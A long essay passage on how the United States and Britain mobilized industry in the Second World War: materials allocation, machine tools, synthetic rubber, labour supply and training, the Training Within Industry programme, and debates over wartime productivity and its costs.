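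Monthly figures suggest that the Controlled Materials Plan came too late to deserve the enormous credit earlier writers gave it for the near-doubling of munitions output between 1942 and 1943. The plan began on a limited basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when munitions output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested for changes in the trend and found that most kinds of production sped up in January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Only ammunition sped up again in between, in February 1943, before the plan had started. In the Maritime Commission's shipyards, output per hour rose by about 12 per cent between July 1943 and its first peak a few months later. That is the most the plan could have added there, and long production runs probably explain much of it.

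The plan did bring some improvements. It made the services work out their needs a quarter at a time, and approved programmes no longer depended on priority ratings to get metal. Shipyards' steel stocks fell to a low in August 1943, possibly because the yards were hoarding less, but soon rose again. The aircraft agency avoided some of the plan's discipline for two quarters by overstating its aluminium needs.

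These tests do not establish whether central direction as a whole sped up production. The bans on civilian goods and the cuts to military programmes came in 1941 and 1942, early enough to affect the years of fastest growth. *Full Tide of War* calls the cuts a major first step towards maximum output, and the stoppages of 1942 support that judgement.

### British materials and British workers

Britain had run into problems with priorities earlier, in the summer of 1940, when ministers gave aircraft and a few other weapons first call on materials and firms making everything else soon ran short. The government came to rely more on allocating each department a fixed amount of steel and other materials. It also had fewer rival buyers to satisfy than the United States did, because civilian ministries bought most of Britain's weapons, while the American army and navy bought their own.

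By late 1942 Britain was shorter of people than of steel. When ministers drew up a manpower budget for 1943, the armed forces and war industries wanted roughly a million more people than the country could supply. Ministers allocated workers much as they allocated steel, and a department that got too few had to cut its programme however much metal it had. Britain could import steel or finished weapons from the United States, but it had no comparable source of extra workers.

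The United States reached this limit later and less completely. The War Production Board wrote in a 1945 report that mines, foundries, textile mills and most aircraft plants desperately needed workers by late 1944. American planners had been able to concentrate on metal in 1942 and 1943 partly because the country had started with so many unemployed people.

### Machine tools

A new factory also needed machine tools, which were much slower to make than steel plate. According to American Machinist, Mason Britton, who worked out the American priority system for machine tools, found that officials wanted new plants but generally did not realize the buildings would be worthless without the tools.

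Foreign orders started the machine-tool industry's expansion, as they had in aircraft. Exports normally took 20 to 25 per cent of American machine-tool output, but early in the European war TIME estimated their share at nearly half. TIME's *MANUFACTURING* reports that deliveries rose from $200 million in 1939 to $840 million in 1941, roughly doubling each year. The workforce grew from 43,000 to 110,000 over the same two years, so deliveries per worker rose by 64 per cent. Longer hours and higher prices presumably account for part of that. TIME's *Tooling up for 44-54?* puts 1941 deliveries at $775 million, which would reduce the gain per worker to about 52 per cent.

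Toolmakers could not expand freely because they needed machine tools themselves. TIME's *PRODUCTION* described the same difficulty when the United States rearmed for the Korean War. If the industry makes 100 machines a month and keeps 20 to enlarge its own shops, its customers get only 80. The larger shops will eventually supply them with more, but in an emergency every customer wants its machines immediately.

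Extra shifts were a quicker way to raise output. In the spring of 1941 President Roosevelt called for work around the clock, seven days a week, and William Knudsen, who was still directing defence production, appealed to toolmakers to start three shifts immediately. But each new shift needed skilled machinists, and the army was drafting some of them. Knudsen and his deputy planned to request deferments for essential craftsmen, according to the news report *Army may send skilled men back to work* (1941). Nelson says in his memoirs, as quoted by Rosenblatt, that the shortage eased somewhat but never went away.

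Officials also rationed machine tools by ranking orders on a separate scale of "urgency standings", as described in *General Priorities Program*, a volume of the atomic bomb project's official history. When one factory got a lathe sooner, another usually had to wait longer, so ranking could only ensure that the most urgent factories opened first.

At the time of Pearl Harbor, the machine-tool industry was delivering $100 million in tools a month. The War Production Board then asked for $166 million a month in 1942, or about $2 billion over the year. The toolmakers' association later expected $1.5 billion, which was still ten times a normal year's output. Machine-tool production peaked in 1942, about a year before most kinds of munitions. Firms needed far fewer tools once they had equipped their factories, which then had years of production ahead.

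### Synthetic rubber

The United States had effectively no domestic source of natural rubber, and by April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all its rubber imports. The government could have prepared by stockpiling rubber, growing guayule (a desert shrub that contains it), or making synthetic rubber, but Field, in *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, finds that it had done very little of any of these before Pearl Harbor. He blames Jesse Jones for much of the delay in stockpiling and in building synthetic plants.

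A lack of basic science did not cause the delay. Buna-S, the main synthetic rubber, is made from butadiene and styrene, and German and Soviet factories were already making synthetic rubber from butadiene. In August 1940, American companies had shown officials preliminary plans for plants that could make 100,000 tons a year.

*Full Tide of War* reports that in July 1942 the country had 578,000 long tons of natural rubber and expected to import 53,000 more by January 1944. Military and other essential needs over those 18 months came to 842,000 tons, without any tyres for private cars, which left a shortfall of 211,000 tons. If plants of the size proposed in 1940 had been running at full output by July 1942, they would have made 150,000 tons by January 1944, about 70 per cent of the shortfall.

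Rival plans slowed the synthetic rubber programme. Oil companies wanted to make butadiene from petroleum, while members of Congress from farm states wanted to make it from grain alcohol. Making it from petroleum was closely tied to making aviation fuel and toluene, which is used in explosives, and nobody in Washington had authority over all three, according to TIME's *The Die Is Cast*. Chemical, oil and rubber companies also kept secrets from one another. The War Production Board's rubber branch took six weeks to get data on synthetic processes released to other firms.

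In July 1942 Congress voted to create an independent rubber agency with first claim on materials. Roosevelt vetoed the bill and instead asked Bernard Baruch, who had run industrial mobilization in the First World War, to lead a quick survey. Baruch's Rubber Survey Committee left most of the existing programme in place and added plants, including one to make butadiene from grain. It raised the target from 800,000 to 1.1 million tons a year and recommended national petrol rationing, mainly to save tyres. William Jeffers, a railway president, then took charge of the programme as Rubber Director.

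The plant at Institute, West Virginia, shipped its first rubber within eight months of starting construction on its rubber units. Nearly 7,000 men worked around the clock in 12-hour shifts. They began the units in August 1942, and the first rubber shipped on 31 March 1943, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. But by the end of May the plant had made only a million pounds, or about 450 long tons. TIME's *RUBBER* gives its capacity as 90,000 tons a year, so it ran at roughly 3 per cent of capacity in those two months.

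The United States made 3,721 tons of Buna-S in 1942, 182,259 in 1943 and 670,268 in 1944, according to the teaching website PSLC. It therefore took about two years to reach volume production after losing its supply of natural rubber. Output in 1943 was less than half the 400,000 tons that officials had scheduled in mid-1942. Rationing, the stockpile, reclaimed rubber and other synthetics presumably covered the difference.

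Most of the programme's early plants were already under way when Jeffers, who gets much of the credit for it, arrived. In mid-1943 TIME's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* reported that the first 250,000 tons of annual capacity all came from plans made before the Baruch report. The article attributed part of the progress to a decision in the summer of 1942 to stop changing the technology.

The late start also meant that rubber plants competed with escort vessels and aircraft for materials and components, in the same months that other shortages were stopping production lines. The plants would have faced far less competition in 1940.

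### Government direction or business initiative?

Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge* (2012) gives most of the credit for American war production to businessmen, above all Knudsen and the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser. The historian Mark Wilson argues in *Destructive Creation* (2016) that the government did much more than such accounts acknowledge. It paid for and owned a large share of the new plant and closely supervised the firms that used it. He adds that business leaders worked hard during the war to promote the story that private enterprise was responsible for war production.

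The official histories tend to credit central control. The Bureau of the Budget's *Full Tide of War* calls Eberstadt's reforms "epochal", but the Bureau had helped design the system it was judging. Its staff had drafted or revised several of the orders that set up the wartime agencies. Even Herman says the Controlled Materials Plan solved an important problem.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that markets did much of the coordinating that most historians credit to planners. They compare the mobilization to the California gold rush. Once the government offered good prices for munitions and for the factories to make them, firms and workers quickly entered the work without waiting for instructions. Newcomers did especially well. Kaiser entered shipbuilding, magnesium and steel, and Richard Reynolds used a government loan to enter aluminium refining. After-tax corporate profits rose about 40 per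 cent between 1939 and 1942.

The gold rush comparison explains why so many firms came forward, but it fits the financing poorly. Gold miners mostly risked their own money, while the government paid for much of the plant that Kaiser and Alcoa used. The comparison also does not explain how scarce steel was divided among firms. In a gold rush, the price of shovels rises until some people stop buying them. Wartime controls kept the price of steel from rising this way, so officials needed another way to decide which firms would go without.

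Government and business were also hard to separate. Knudsen, Nelson, Eberstadt and Jeffers, who all ran parts of the mobilization, were businessmen. The historian Paul Koistinen argues that executives on loan from large companies protected those companies' interests. Gropman is unsympathetic to this criticism and asks where else the country could have turned in an emergency. Koistinen's argument is more convincing for 1940 and 1941, when many firms were still reluctant to give up civilian sales, than for 1942.

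Public money and guaranteed orders probably did more than the allocation systems to speed up the change. They removed firms' main reason to wait, and companies such as Alcoa responded quickly and on a large scale. Firms then supplied most of the engineering and management, which officials could not have provided. Bad administration caused some avoidable delay, most clearly in rubber, but Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that much of the early delay in munitions was the time it takes to build and equip a factory. The shortage of machine tools supports this view, because in 1941 even a firm with a signed contract, a finished building and a top priority could still be waiting for its lathes.

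## Finding and training workers and managers

Firms needed workers to run their machines, and in 1940 the United States had a large reserve of unemployed people. About 8 million Americans, or 14.6 per cent of the civilian labour force, were unemployed by the standard estimate, which includes people on government relief projects. The economist Michael Darby counted those people as employed and still put the rate at 9.5 per cent. The reserve had almost gone by 1944, when the standard estimate reached its wartime low of 1.2 per cent.

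Much of the country's plant had also stood idle. American steelworks used about 40 per cent of their capacity in 1938, just over 80 per cent in 1940 and 97 per cent in 1941. The average factory worker's week rose from about 38 hours in 1940 to 45 in 1944, an increase of nearly a fifth.

### How much came from slack

The table gives rounded official estimates in millions of people. The two governments counted differently, so comparing years within a country is safer than comparing the two countries.

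| | US 1940 | US 1944 | Britain 1939 | Britain 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 8.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Armed forces | 0.5 | 11.4 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| In civilian work | 47.5 | 54.0 | 18.0 | 17.4 |
| Women in the workforce | 14 | 19 | 5.1 | 7.3 |

American employers and armed forces together took on about 17 million more people between 1940 and 1944. Falling unemployment accounted for over 7 million of them. The other 10 million or so were additions to the workforce, about half of them women. The rest included teenagers who left school early, older men who delayed retirement or returned from it, and people added by ordinary population growth. Many people also moved to find war work. By March 1945, more than 15 million civilians were living in a different county than at the time of Pearl Harbor.

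Britain had far fewer idle people to call on. Its armed forces grew by over 4 million, more than the unemployed and new entrants to the workforce could supply, so civilian employment fell. Munitions industries still gained about 2 million workers, while less essential trades such as building, clothing and shopkeeping lost more than 3 million.

Hiring unemployed workers takes much less reorganization than moving people who already have jobs. If an aircraft plant hires a machinist from a busy tractor factory, that factory has to replace him, change its methods or make fewer tractors, whereas hiring an unemployed man takes no worker from another firm. An economy with 8 million unemployed can therefore expand one industry very quickly while most of the others carry on as before. The speed of that expansion is poor evidence of how fast a fully employed economy could do the same.

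Unemployed workers account for only part of the American expansion. Unemployment fell from 9.9 per cent in 1941 to 4.7 per cent in 1942 and 1.9 per cent in 1943. Aircraft output grew fastest in 1941 but still rose steeply in 1943. By then firms were relying on people new to the workforce, better methods and workers who had left other jobs. Construction employment, for example, roughly halved between 1942 and 1944 as builders finished the new plants.

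Britain is a better test than America of how fast people can be moved out of existing jobs, and its aircraft output grew much more slowly than America's after 1941. But Britain had started expanding earlier and was switching to larger aircraft, so the shortage of people explains only part of the difference.

### Breaking up skilled jobs

Most of the unemployed lacked the skills that war plants needed most. Toolmakers and machinists were scarce in 1940 even though millions of people were out of work, and an apprenticeship took years. Employers dealt with the shortage mainly by redesigning the jobs.

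In the summer of 1940, American arms production needed 350 more lens grinders, in a trade that took five years or more to master. Staff at Training Within Industry (TWI), a new government service, studied the work and found that it consisted of twenty operations, only a few of which needed great precision. They proposed training newcomers in the fourteen easier operations and keeping the experienced grinders for the rest, according to *How to Quickly Multiply Skilled Workers*, a consultant's retelling of a report by the service's director. AllAboutLean, a website on manufacturing methods, reports that training time fell from sixty months to less than four after the change.

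The newcomers had spent four months learning the easier part of a five-year trade. Output still depended on the experienced grinders, but each of them could now work on many more lenses. If the six hardest operations took 40 per cent of the total work, for instance, the same grinders could handle two and a half times as many lenses as before. Any further increase would require more fully skilled people or a way to simplify the hard operations too.

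The Wright company, which made aircraft engines, applied the same idea to a whole factory. The Office of Production Management's *Meeting the Need for Skilled Workers in a New Airplane Engine Plant* describes how Wright prepared to staff its new plant at Lockland, Ohio, in 1941. The plant would need 10,000 people, 8,000 of them in the machine shop, and many parts had to be accurate to two ten-thousandths of an inch. Wright split the skilled jobs into single operations and forecast month by month how many people each operation would need.

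Before Wright's plant opened, trainee machine operators took a three-month course. Wright cut it to four weeks once production began in June 1941. Trainees spent the first week on blueprints, measuring instruments and workshop arithmetic, and the other three learning to run one machine by practicing on rejected engine parts. They then worked beside an experienced operator for six to eight weeks, so a beginner still took ten to twelve weeks to qualify.

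Wright moved its experienced people into supervision and teaching. It brought more than 200 supervisors and other key men from its older factories and picked some of its best machinists as instructors. It chose 100 lead-men from the graduates of the longer course to look after small groups of operators. It also encouraged operators to learn to set up their own machines, for extra pay. The Office of Production Management's *Upgrading and Fulltime Instructors Solve Problems of Expansion in Radio Manufacture* describes a similar division of jobs at Bendix Radio in Maryland, which had to quadruple a workforce of 350.

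Expanding this way took skilled machinists away from production to teach. It also depended on slack in the labor market. News of the Lockland plant brought so many applications that Wright could insist on high-school or vocational-school graduates, and many of its trainees had spent two or more years at college. Wright had paid people on the three-month course but paid nothing to those on the shorter one. An employer would have found it much harder to set such terms in 1944.

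### British dilution and labour controls

British engineering unions called the use of less-skilled people in skilled jobs "dilution". Craftsmen had good reason to fear it, since an employer who had split a trade into simple operations might never need a fully trained man again. In 1939 the Amalgamated Engineering Union agreed with employers that less-skilled men could do craft work when no craftsmen were available. A second agreement in May 1940 covered women. A woman who took over a skilled man's job would get his full rate after 32 weeks if she could do it without extra supervision or help.

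That condition gave employers a reason to claim that women needed help, and it caused many disputes over pay. The agreements also treated dilution as temporary. Firms were to record each change, and in 1942 Parliament passed an act promising to restore pre-war practices after the war. The unions therefore gave up very little permanently, which probably made it easier to agree quickly.

In May 1940 Parliament also gave the government power to direct almost anyone to any work. Ernest Bevin, a union leader whom Churchill had just made Minister of Labour, used this power sparingly at first. Under his Essential Work Order of March 1941, workers in listed firms needed an official's permission to leave, and employers needed it to dismiss them. In return the firms had to guarantee a minimum weekly wage and provide decent working conditions. Women began registering for war work that spring, one age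 group at a time. In December Parliament made unmarried women in their twenties liable for conscription, though they could choose industry or civil defence instead of the armed forces.

The United States never adopted a comparable law, although Roosevelt asked Congress for one in January 1944. American officials relied on high wages, draft exemptions and local hiring rules, and plants such as Willow Run kept losing workers they had just trained. Britain showed that a government can move millions of people out of ordinary jobs within about four years, but it used powers over individual workers that no company has and few governments would claim in peacetime.

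### Training the supervisors

As plants filled with beginners, they also had to appoint supervisors who had never supervised anyone. Training Within Industry (TWI), which the American government set up in August 1940, two months after the fall of France, eventually concentrated on these new supervisors. It first offered war contractors free advice on almost any labour or production problem. Huntzinger's *The Roots of Lean* recounts that requests soon overwhelmed its staff. In November 1940 TWI published a bulletin on how to instruct a new worker and expected plants to apply the method themselves. Most needed far more help, so TWI developed short courses that followed a fixed script.

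The War Manpower Commission's *Management and Skilled Supervision* (1944) describes three courses for supervisors:

- Job Instruction taught them to prepare a new worker, show him the job one step at a time, have him do it while explaining the key points, and then check on him less and less often.
- Job Methods taught them to list every detail of a job, ask why each was necessary, and then remove, combine, rearrange or simplify the details.
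- Job Relations taught them to deal with a dispute by collecting the facts, considering the possible actions, taking one and checking the result.

A fourth course taught each plant's training director how to plan training for the whole plant. Each of the supervisors' courses had five two-hour sessions for a group of ten, who spent eight of the ten hours practising on problems from their own work. One steel company reported that it had cut the time needed to train an overhead-crane operator from six weeks to less than seven days. That is a bigger achievement than the lens grinders' four months, because the operator still learned the whole job, but the company's report appears in a booklet that promoted the courses.

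TWI could reach so many plants because it mostly trained trainers. In plants with about 50 or more supervisors, it normally spent a week preparing one of the company's own employees, who then taught the course to the supervisors. A trainer who took one group of ten a week would reach 500 supervisors in a year, and each of them would use the method with his own workers. TWI never had more than 415 staff. By the time it closed in September 1945, it had issued 1,750,650 certificates in 16,511 plants and unions, according to its final report, as cited by Huntzinger. More than a million were for Job Instruction. The number of people trained was presumably smaller, since some took more than one course.

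The service's own surveys give too favourable a picture to be of much use. Among plants that reported results, the share claiming that production had risen by at least 25 per cent grew from 37 per cent in May 1943 to 86 per cent in September 1945. Their managers had no reliable way to tell how much of an increase came from a ten-hour course and how much from new equipment, larger orders or experience.

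### Measuring the effect

*The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2021) provides a much better test. It traces the accounts of 11,575 war contractors that had applied to TWI, from 1935 to 1955. TWI trained 6,056 of these firms in at least one course and never reached the other 5,519, mainly because it ran short of instructors. An instructor normally taught a single course in one of 364 local areas and then went back to an ordinary job. Two firms in the same county and industry might therefore apply on the same day, but only one would get the training because they were in different areas.

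For their main estimates, Bianchi and Giorcelli compared firms that took one course with firms that took none, measuring each group's change from the year before training. Within a year, sales at the trained firms rose 5.3 per cent relative to the untrained ones. The gap peaked at 21.7 per cent in the eighth year and was 16 per cent in the tenth. Productivity (TFP) rose 6 per cent within a year and 27 per cent after ten years. After the initial gain, trained firms' productivity grew about 1.8 per cent a year faster than that of the others for a decade.

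The changes at the firms matched the courses they had taken. After Job Instruction, firms spent more on routine maintenance and less on repairs and injuries. After Job Methods, they held less inventory. After Job Relations, which had the largest effects, they had fewer strikes and were more likely to pay for performance. The gains mostly lasted after senior managers left. They also spread to some of the firms' suppliers and customers, but not to nearby war contractors that had never applied. The 57 per cent of applicants that had to switch to a different broad class of product during the war also gained from the training, but less than the others did.

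These are very large effects for ten hours of teaching, and the estimates depend on training having been assigned close to randomly. Bianchi and Giorcelli say that TWI served firms in the order they applied, but according to the War Manpower Commission's booklet, TWI ranked plants by their importance to the war effort. Many trainers were also on loan from the companies they taught, so a well-run firm that could spare a good manager may have had a better chance of getting a course. However, Bianchi and Giorcelli found that trained and untrained firms had followed the same trends before the training, and that neither a firm's size nor the value of its war contracts predicted whether it would be trained.

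There may also be a problem in the employment records or in the matching of firms. An average of 1,038 employees per applicant implies about 12 million workers in all, more than all of American manufacturing employed in 1939. This does not necessarily distort the comparison between the two groups. Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023) reproduced the main results, which also held under other statistical methods, but they used the same data and so could not settle whether it has this problem.

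Even if the estimates are right, the training came too late to explain the fastest growth in war production. Only 8 per cent of the trained firms took a course before 1943, and most of the productivity gain came after the war. The study also does not measure the effect of wartime pressure, because the untrained firms had war contracts too. Pressure contributed indirectly, as it led the government to create the service and employers to lend it their staff.

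The courses spread methods that well-run firms already used. Their director, Channing Dooley, wrote, "There is nothing new about TWI programs." *Social Science and State Policy in World War II* (Breen 2002) traces the programs to two existing schools of management thought, scientific management and the newer human relations approach. An instructor with a manual could teach such methods almost anywhere, but could not have taught aircraft firms to run a moving line in 1940, because the firms had yet to work out how to do it. Some firms may need a new form of organization to use AI well, and they would be in a similar position until one of them found it.

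American firms lost interest in the courses after 1945, although they could still buy the manuals. They had plenty of orders and many of their foreign rivals were in ruins, so they had little reason to change. Former TWI staff brought the courses to Japan after the war, and Job Methods became a main source of Toyota's system of continuous improvement. Bianchi and Giorcelli note that American firms returned to this kind of training only when Japanese competition threatened them in the late 1970s.

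## What the speed cost

American factories produced far more in 1944 than in 1941, but they also used far more labour and equipment. Field (2023), in *The Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that manufacturing's total factor productivity (TFP), its output relative to the labour and equipment used, fell by 1.4 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948. The fall was steeper during the war, averaging 3.7 per cent a year from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1 per cent a year from 1941 to 1945. Between 1929 and 1941, a period that includes most of the Depression, TFP had risen by 3.05 per cent a year.

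At those rates, TFP was about 11 per cent below its 1941 level in 1944 and 18 per cent below it in 1945. Nearly half of that fall came in the final year, when firms were losing war contracts and starting to switch back to civilian goods. By 1948 TFP had recovered about half of the loss.

### The calculation for 1941 to 1948

Field gives labour a weight of 0.7 and capital a weight of 0.3, and counts the output growth they leave unexplained as TFP growth:

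TFP growth = output growth − (0.7 × labour growth) − (0.3 × capital growth)

Field (2025) puts the growth of manufacturing capital, including government-owned plant, at 6.75 per cent a year. The output and labour figures below come from his *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018).

| | Growth (per cent a year) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 1.94 | 0.7 | 1.36 |
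| Capital | 6.75 | 0.3 | 2.02 |
| Labour and capital together | – | – | 3.38 |
| Output | 1.98 | – | – |
| TFP (1.98 − 3.38) | −1.40 | – | – |

Output and labour grew at almost the same rate from 1941 to 1948, so output per hour barely changed even though workers had much more capital to work with. As a result, total factor productivity fell.

The size of the fall therefore depends on which capital is counted. The 2018 paper counted only private capital, which grew by 3.9 per cent a year, and found that TFP fell by 0.55 per cent a year. Field now adds government plant, which in 1948 was equal to about 32 per cent of private capital, and this makes the fall larger. If much of that plant stood idle, the larger fall partly reflects wasted construction, and the factories in use may have been nearly as productive as in 1941. But even stagnant output per hour was a poor result after growth of 3.2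 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941.

How much of the shortfall the war caused depends on how fast manufacturing TFP would have grown without it. Field assumes that it would have kept growing at its 1930s rate, which puts its 1948 level about 27 per cent below where it would have been. But growth had already slowed from about 5 per cent a year in the 1920s, and it averaged only 1.5 per cent a year between 1949 and 1973. If TFP would have grown at that postwar rate from 1941, the shortfall would be about 18 per cent.

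### Why factories became less productive

Field attributes the drop in productivity mainly to the sudden change in what factories made. In his year-by-year account, quoted in Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023), productivity dropped sharply in 1942 as firms replaced machinery for familiar products and struggled to make unfamiliar ones. It improved in 1943 as people learned their new jobs, though not enough to make up the loss. It fell again in 1944, when a second round of product changes began, and fell even faster in 1945.

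Plants also stood idle more often than the popular image of round-the-clock production suggests. Field (2026) writes in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* that firms often had to stop or delay work for lack of materials, parts such as heat exchangers, and, by mid-1943, workers. If a plant waits one week in ten for a part, it loses a tenth of its output but still has to pay its staff. Its manager then has reason to hoard parts, which leaves another plant short. Under cost-plus contracts, the government usually paid for the idle hours and extra stock.

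Enemy action made the shortages worse. It cut off supplies of natural rubber, and German submarines shut down the fleet of 250 tankers that carried oil from Texas and Louisiana to the East Coast.

Most of these problems ended with the war, so they cannot explain why productivity was still low in 1948. Field argues that it was low because most of what firms had learned applied to products they soon stopped making. American factories had built 18,482 B-24 bombers, but they built only 742 of the post-war B-52. Aircraft, ships and other transport equipment except cars made up 2.2 per cent of manufacturing output in 1941, 20.7 per cent in 1944 and 2.7 per cent in 1948. Field thinks that firms learned a great deal about making particular models, a moderate amount about making aircraft in general, and almost nothing that applied to manufacturing as a whole. Meanwhile, the car companies did no design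 work on new models for thirty months.

Field's finding is compatible with the evidence that shipyards and aircraft plants improved with experience. A car firm that starts making guns may get better at it every month and still be less productive than it was at making cars, because it starts at a much lower level of productivity.

### The price of a bomber

To compare output across such changes, statisticians divide its money value by a deflator, a price index meant to remove inflation. Field illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary economy that makes only heavy bombers, first the B-24 and then the larger B-29. The B-24 becomes cheaper to build as the factory gains experience. The factory then stops to retool for the B-29, which costs much more at first but also becomes cheaper. Costs would fall at almost every stage, but that would not prove that the factory was more productive at the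 end than before the switch.

Suppose 1,000 workers raise their output of B-24s from 10 a month to 15. They then switch to B-29s and go from 3 a month to 5. If one B-29 is worth three B-24s, their productivity at the end is the same as before the switch. If it is worth four, their productivity has risen by a third, and if it is worth only two, it has fallen by a third.

The B-29 cost about three times as much as the B-24. It could fly further and carry more, and it had a pressurized cabin and an advanced system for aiming its guns. Nobody could use market prices to measure what those improvements were worth, because the government was the only buyer. Official economists during the war assumed that munitions prices were flat. Several prominent economists disputed this at the time, including Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics.

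Field deflates all manufacturing output with price indexes for consumer goods, although munitions made up roughly 40 per cent of that output in 1944. Munitions prices appear to have risen much less than civilian prices, so his method may understate wartime output. If real munitions output in 1944 was about 30 per cent higher than his method implies, the entire fall in TFP since 1941 disappears. But official indexes also missed some of the wartime inflation in consumer goods, which makes output look too high.

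The Federal Reserve's index of industrial production cannot settle the question, because by 1944 more than half of it was based on hours worked, which statisticians marked up by assumed productivity gains.

The comparison between 1941 and 1948 is more reliable because factories in both years made mostly civilian goods for ordinary customers, and price controls had largely gone by 1948. But it is less useful for measuring the harm done by haste, since it combines the effects of mobilization, demobilization and three years of peace. The figures for 1941 to 1944 cover the more relevant period, but they are less reliable and are most convincing as support for the other evidence of disruption, such as the stoppages and hoarding.

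### Did the war leave industry more capable?

The economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the war permanently raised what the American economy could produce. According to a Bureau of Labor Statistics review, he credits the Depression and the war with the most prolific period of innovation. As Field sets out the argument about the war, firms learned more efficient methods under the pressure to produce, then used them to meet the huge post-war demand for civilian goods. "People do not forget," Gordon writes. He generalizes from the Liberty shipyards to all of manufacturing, because every part of it had made military equipment or components. He estimates that economy-wide TFP grew by about 3.4 per cent a year in the 1940s, nearly twice as fast as in the 1930s.

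Field replies that much of this difference comes from the choice of dates. Gordon measures from 1940 to 1950. In 1940 unemployment was still almost 15 per cent, and measured productivity is usually low in a slump because plants run below capacity. Starting there counts part of the recovery from the Depression as a gain from the war. Field measures between years when the economy was closer to full employment:

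| Estimate of TFP growth for the whole economy | Depression years (per cent a year) | War years (per cent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon, 1930–40 and 1940–50 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Field, 1929–41 and 1941–48 | 2.80 | 2.63 |
| Field, adjusted for unemployment in 1941 | 3.29 | 1.80 |
| Field, also using Gordon's adjustments to capital | 2.81 | 1.69 |

The adjustment for unemployment relies on a pattern Field found in more than a century of data, in which each percentage-point fall in the unemployment rate adds about 1 per cent to TFP. Without this adjustment, growth in the two periods looks much the same. That undermines Gordon's claim that growth nearly doubled, but does not show that the war slowed the economy as a whole. Field's earlier study, *The impact of the Second World War on US productivity growth* (2008), found that TFP outside farming and government grew more slowly between 1941 and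 1948 than before or after.

Field's case is stronger for manufacturing, where Gordon's argument implies the largest gains. The biggest contributions to TFP growth between 1941 and 1948 came instead from shops and wholesalers, railways, and gas and electricity companies. These industries were short of new equipment during the war and may have learned to manage with less, then kept those methods afterwards, which would support a limited version of Gordon's argument. The lasting benefits of wartime management training are another exception to Field's account.

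The war also left behind some useful industries, such as aluminium, whose capacity grew sevenfold between 1939 and 1943. Gordon was still unpersuaded by Field's argument in 2025, but examples of useful wartime knowledge are not enough to refute it, because firms were improving quickly before the war and would presumably have gone on learning without it.

### What civilians went without

American car dealers had about 520,000 unsold cars when production stopped in 1942, and buyers needed a permit to get one. The government rationed petrol and tyres and banned television production from April 1942 to August 1945. Official figures still show total consumer spending, after inflation, rising by 4 or 5 per cent between 1941 and 1944. The population grew almost as fast, so consumption per person hardly changed.

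The economist Robert Higgs, a critic of the idea of "wartime prosperity", thinks even this is too favourable. Price controls hid some inflation, because sellers lowered quality or charged more on the black market. Using a price index that corrects for part of this, he estimates that consumption per person fell by about 6 per cent between 1941 and 1943 and was still below its 1941 level in 1945. The historian Harold Vatter objected that the civilian population fell by nearly 5 million between 1941 and 1944, so the average civilian did better than figures for the whole population imply. Higgs accepts that civilians were probably better off than in the 1930s, but his figures suggest that they gained little from the rise in national output after 1941, while many were working longer hours.

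Housing suffered more. Builders started 619,500 private nonfarm homes in 1941 but only 138,700 in 1944, according to Field's figures, quoted by Conversable Economist. Many people who had moved for war work crowded into poor lodgings, and rent controls gave landlords little reason to pay for repairs.

Factory work also became more dangerous. The rate of disabling injuries per hour worked in manufacturing rose by more than 30 per cent between 1940 and its peak in 1943. Since the working week had also lengthened by nearly a fifth, each worker's yearly risk rose by roughly half. Haste probably contributed through fatigue, night shifts and short training. But workers were also moving into trades such as shipbuilding, which would have been dangerous even without the rush.

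British civilians faced tighter rationing for longer, and as Field notes, Britain had to liquidate its overseas economic empire to pay for the war. By the usual estimates, it sold about £1.1 billion of foreign investments and added nearly £3 billion to its overseas debts. By 1944 its exports had fallen to less than a third of their 1938 volume. Much of this fall was deliberate. Lend-Lease let Britain import goods without earning the money to pay for them, so it could move workers from export industries into munitions. This made a fuller mobilization possible, but after the war Britain had to rebuild its export trade with less income from abroad.

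### Public plants after the war

During the war, private firms invested too little to replace the plant and equipment they wore out. Higgs (2004), in *Wartime Socialization of Investment*, cites official figures that put net private investment between 1942 and 1945 at minus $6.2 billion and net government investment at $99.4 billion. He argues that most of the government's investment had little or no value beyond helping to win the war. The $99.4 billion must include much besides factories, because the government spent only about $15.9 billion on expanding industrial plant, including $7 billion on new plants that contractors ran.

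Much of the equipment in these plants had no later use. According to Field, firms scrapped most of the special-purpose machine tools and the jigs and frames that went with them. The government's stock of surplus goods grew from about $2 billion in early 1945 to $14.4 billion in mid-1946. The government often had only one bidder for a plant, because the building was larger than a peacetime firm needed or inconveniently located.

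The buildings often proved more useful. Garin and Rothbaum (2024) report in *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development* that most of the government-financed plants kept operating after the war. Eighteen large plants that the government had sold by early 1947 went for an average of about 40 per cent of their construction cost. Willow Run eventually passed to General Motors, which used it until 2010. The government's steelworks at Geneva, Utah, which Field calls a white elephant, did not close until 2002.

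Garin and Rothbaum also studied how these plants affected the surrounding areas. The military wanted many new factories away from the main industrial centres, partly for security, and officials often chose whatever suitable land was available quickly. As a result, some counties got a large plant while similar ones did not. Garin and Rothbaum compared 90 counties where the government built plants costing at least $10 million with about 1,400 others, excluding the country's main manufacturing centres. After allowing for population, the two groups had similar incomes and industries before the war.

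By 1970 the counties with large plants had 30 per cent more manufacturing jobs, 20 per cent more people and family incomes 7 to 8 per cent higher than comparable counties. Men born there in the 18 years before the war earned roughly 2.5 per cent more as adults, or about $1,200 a year in 2020 prices. Children from poorer families gained the most. The main reason seems to be that better-paid jobs were available when they grew up. Plants costing between $1 million and $10 million had no detectable effect.

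These local gains do not contradict Field's finding for the country as a whole. A county could gain from a factory that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, or from one that cost more than it was worth. Garin and Rothbaum say their results do not allow a clear conclusion about national growth. The plants benefited from strong post-war demand, little foreign competition and powerful unions. Garin and Rothbaum found no similar effect on local wages from large private plants that opened in the late twentieth century.

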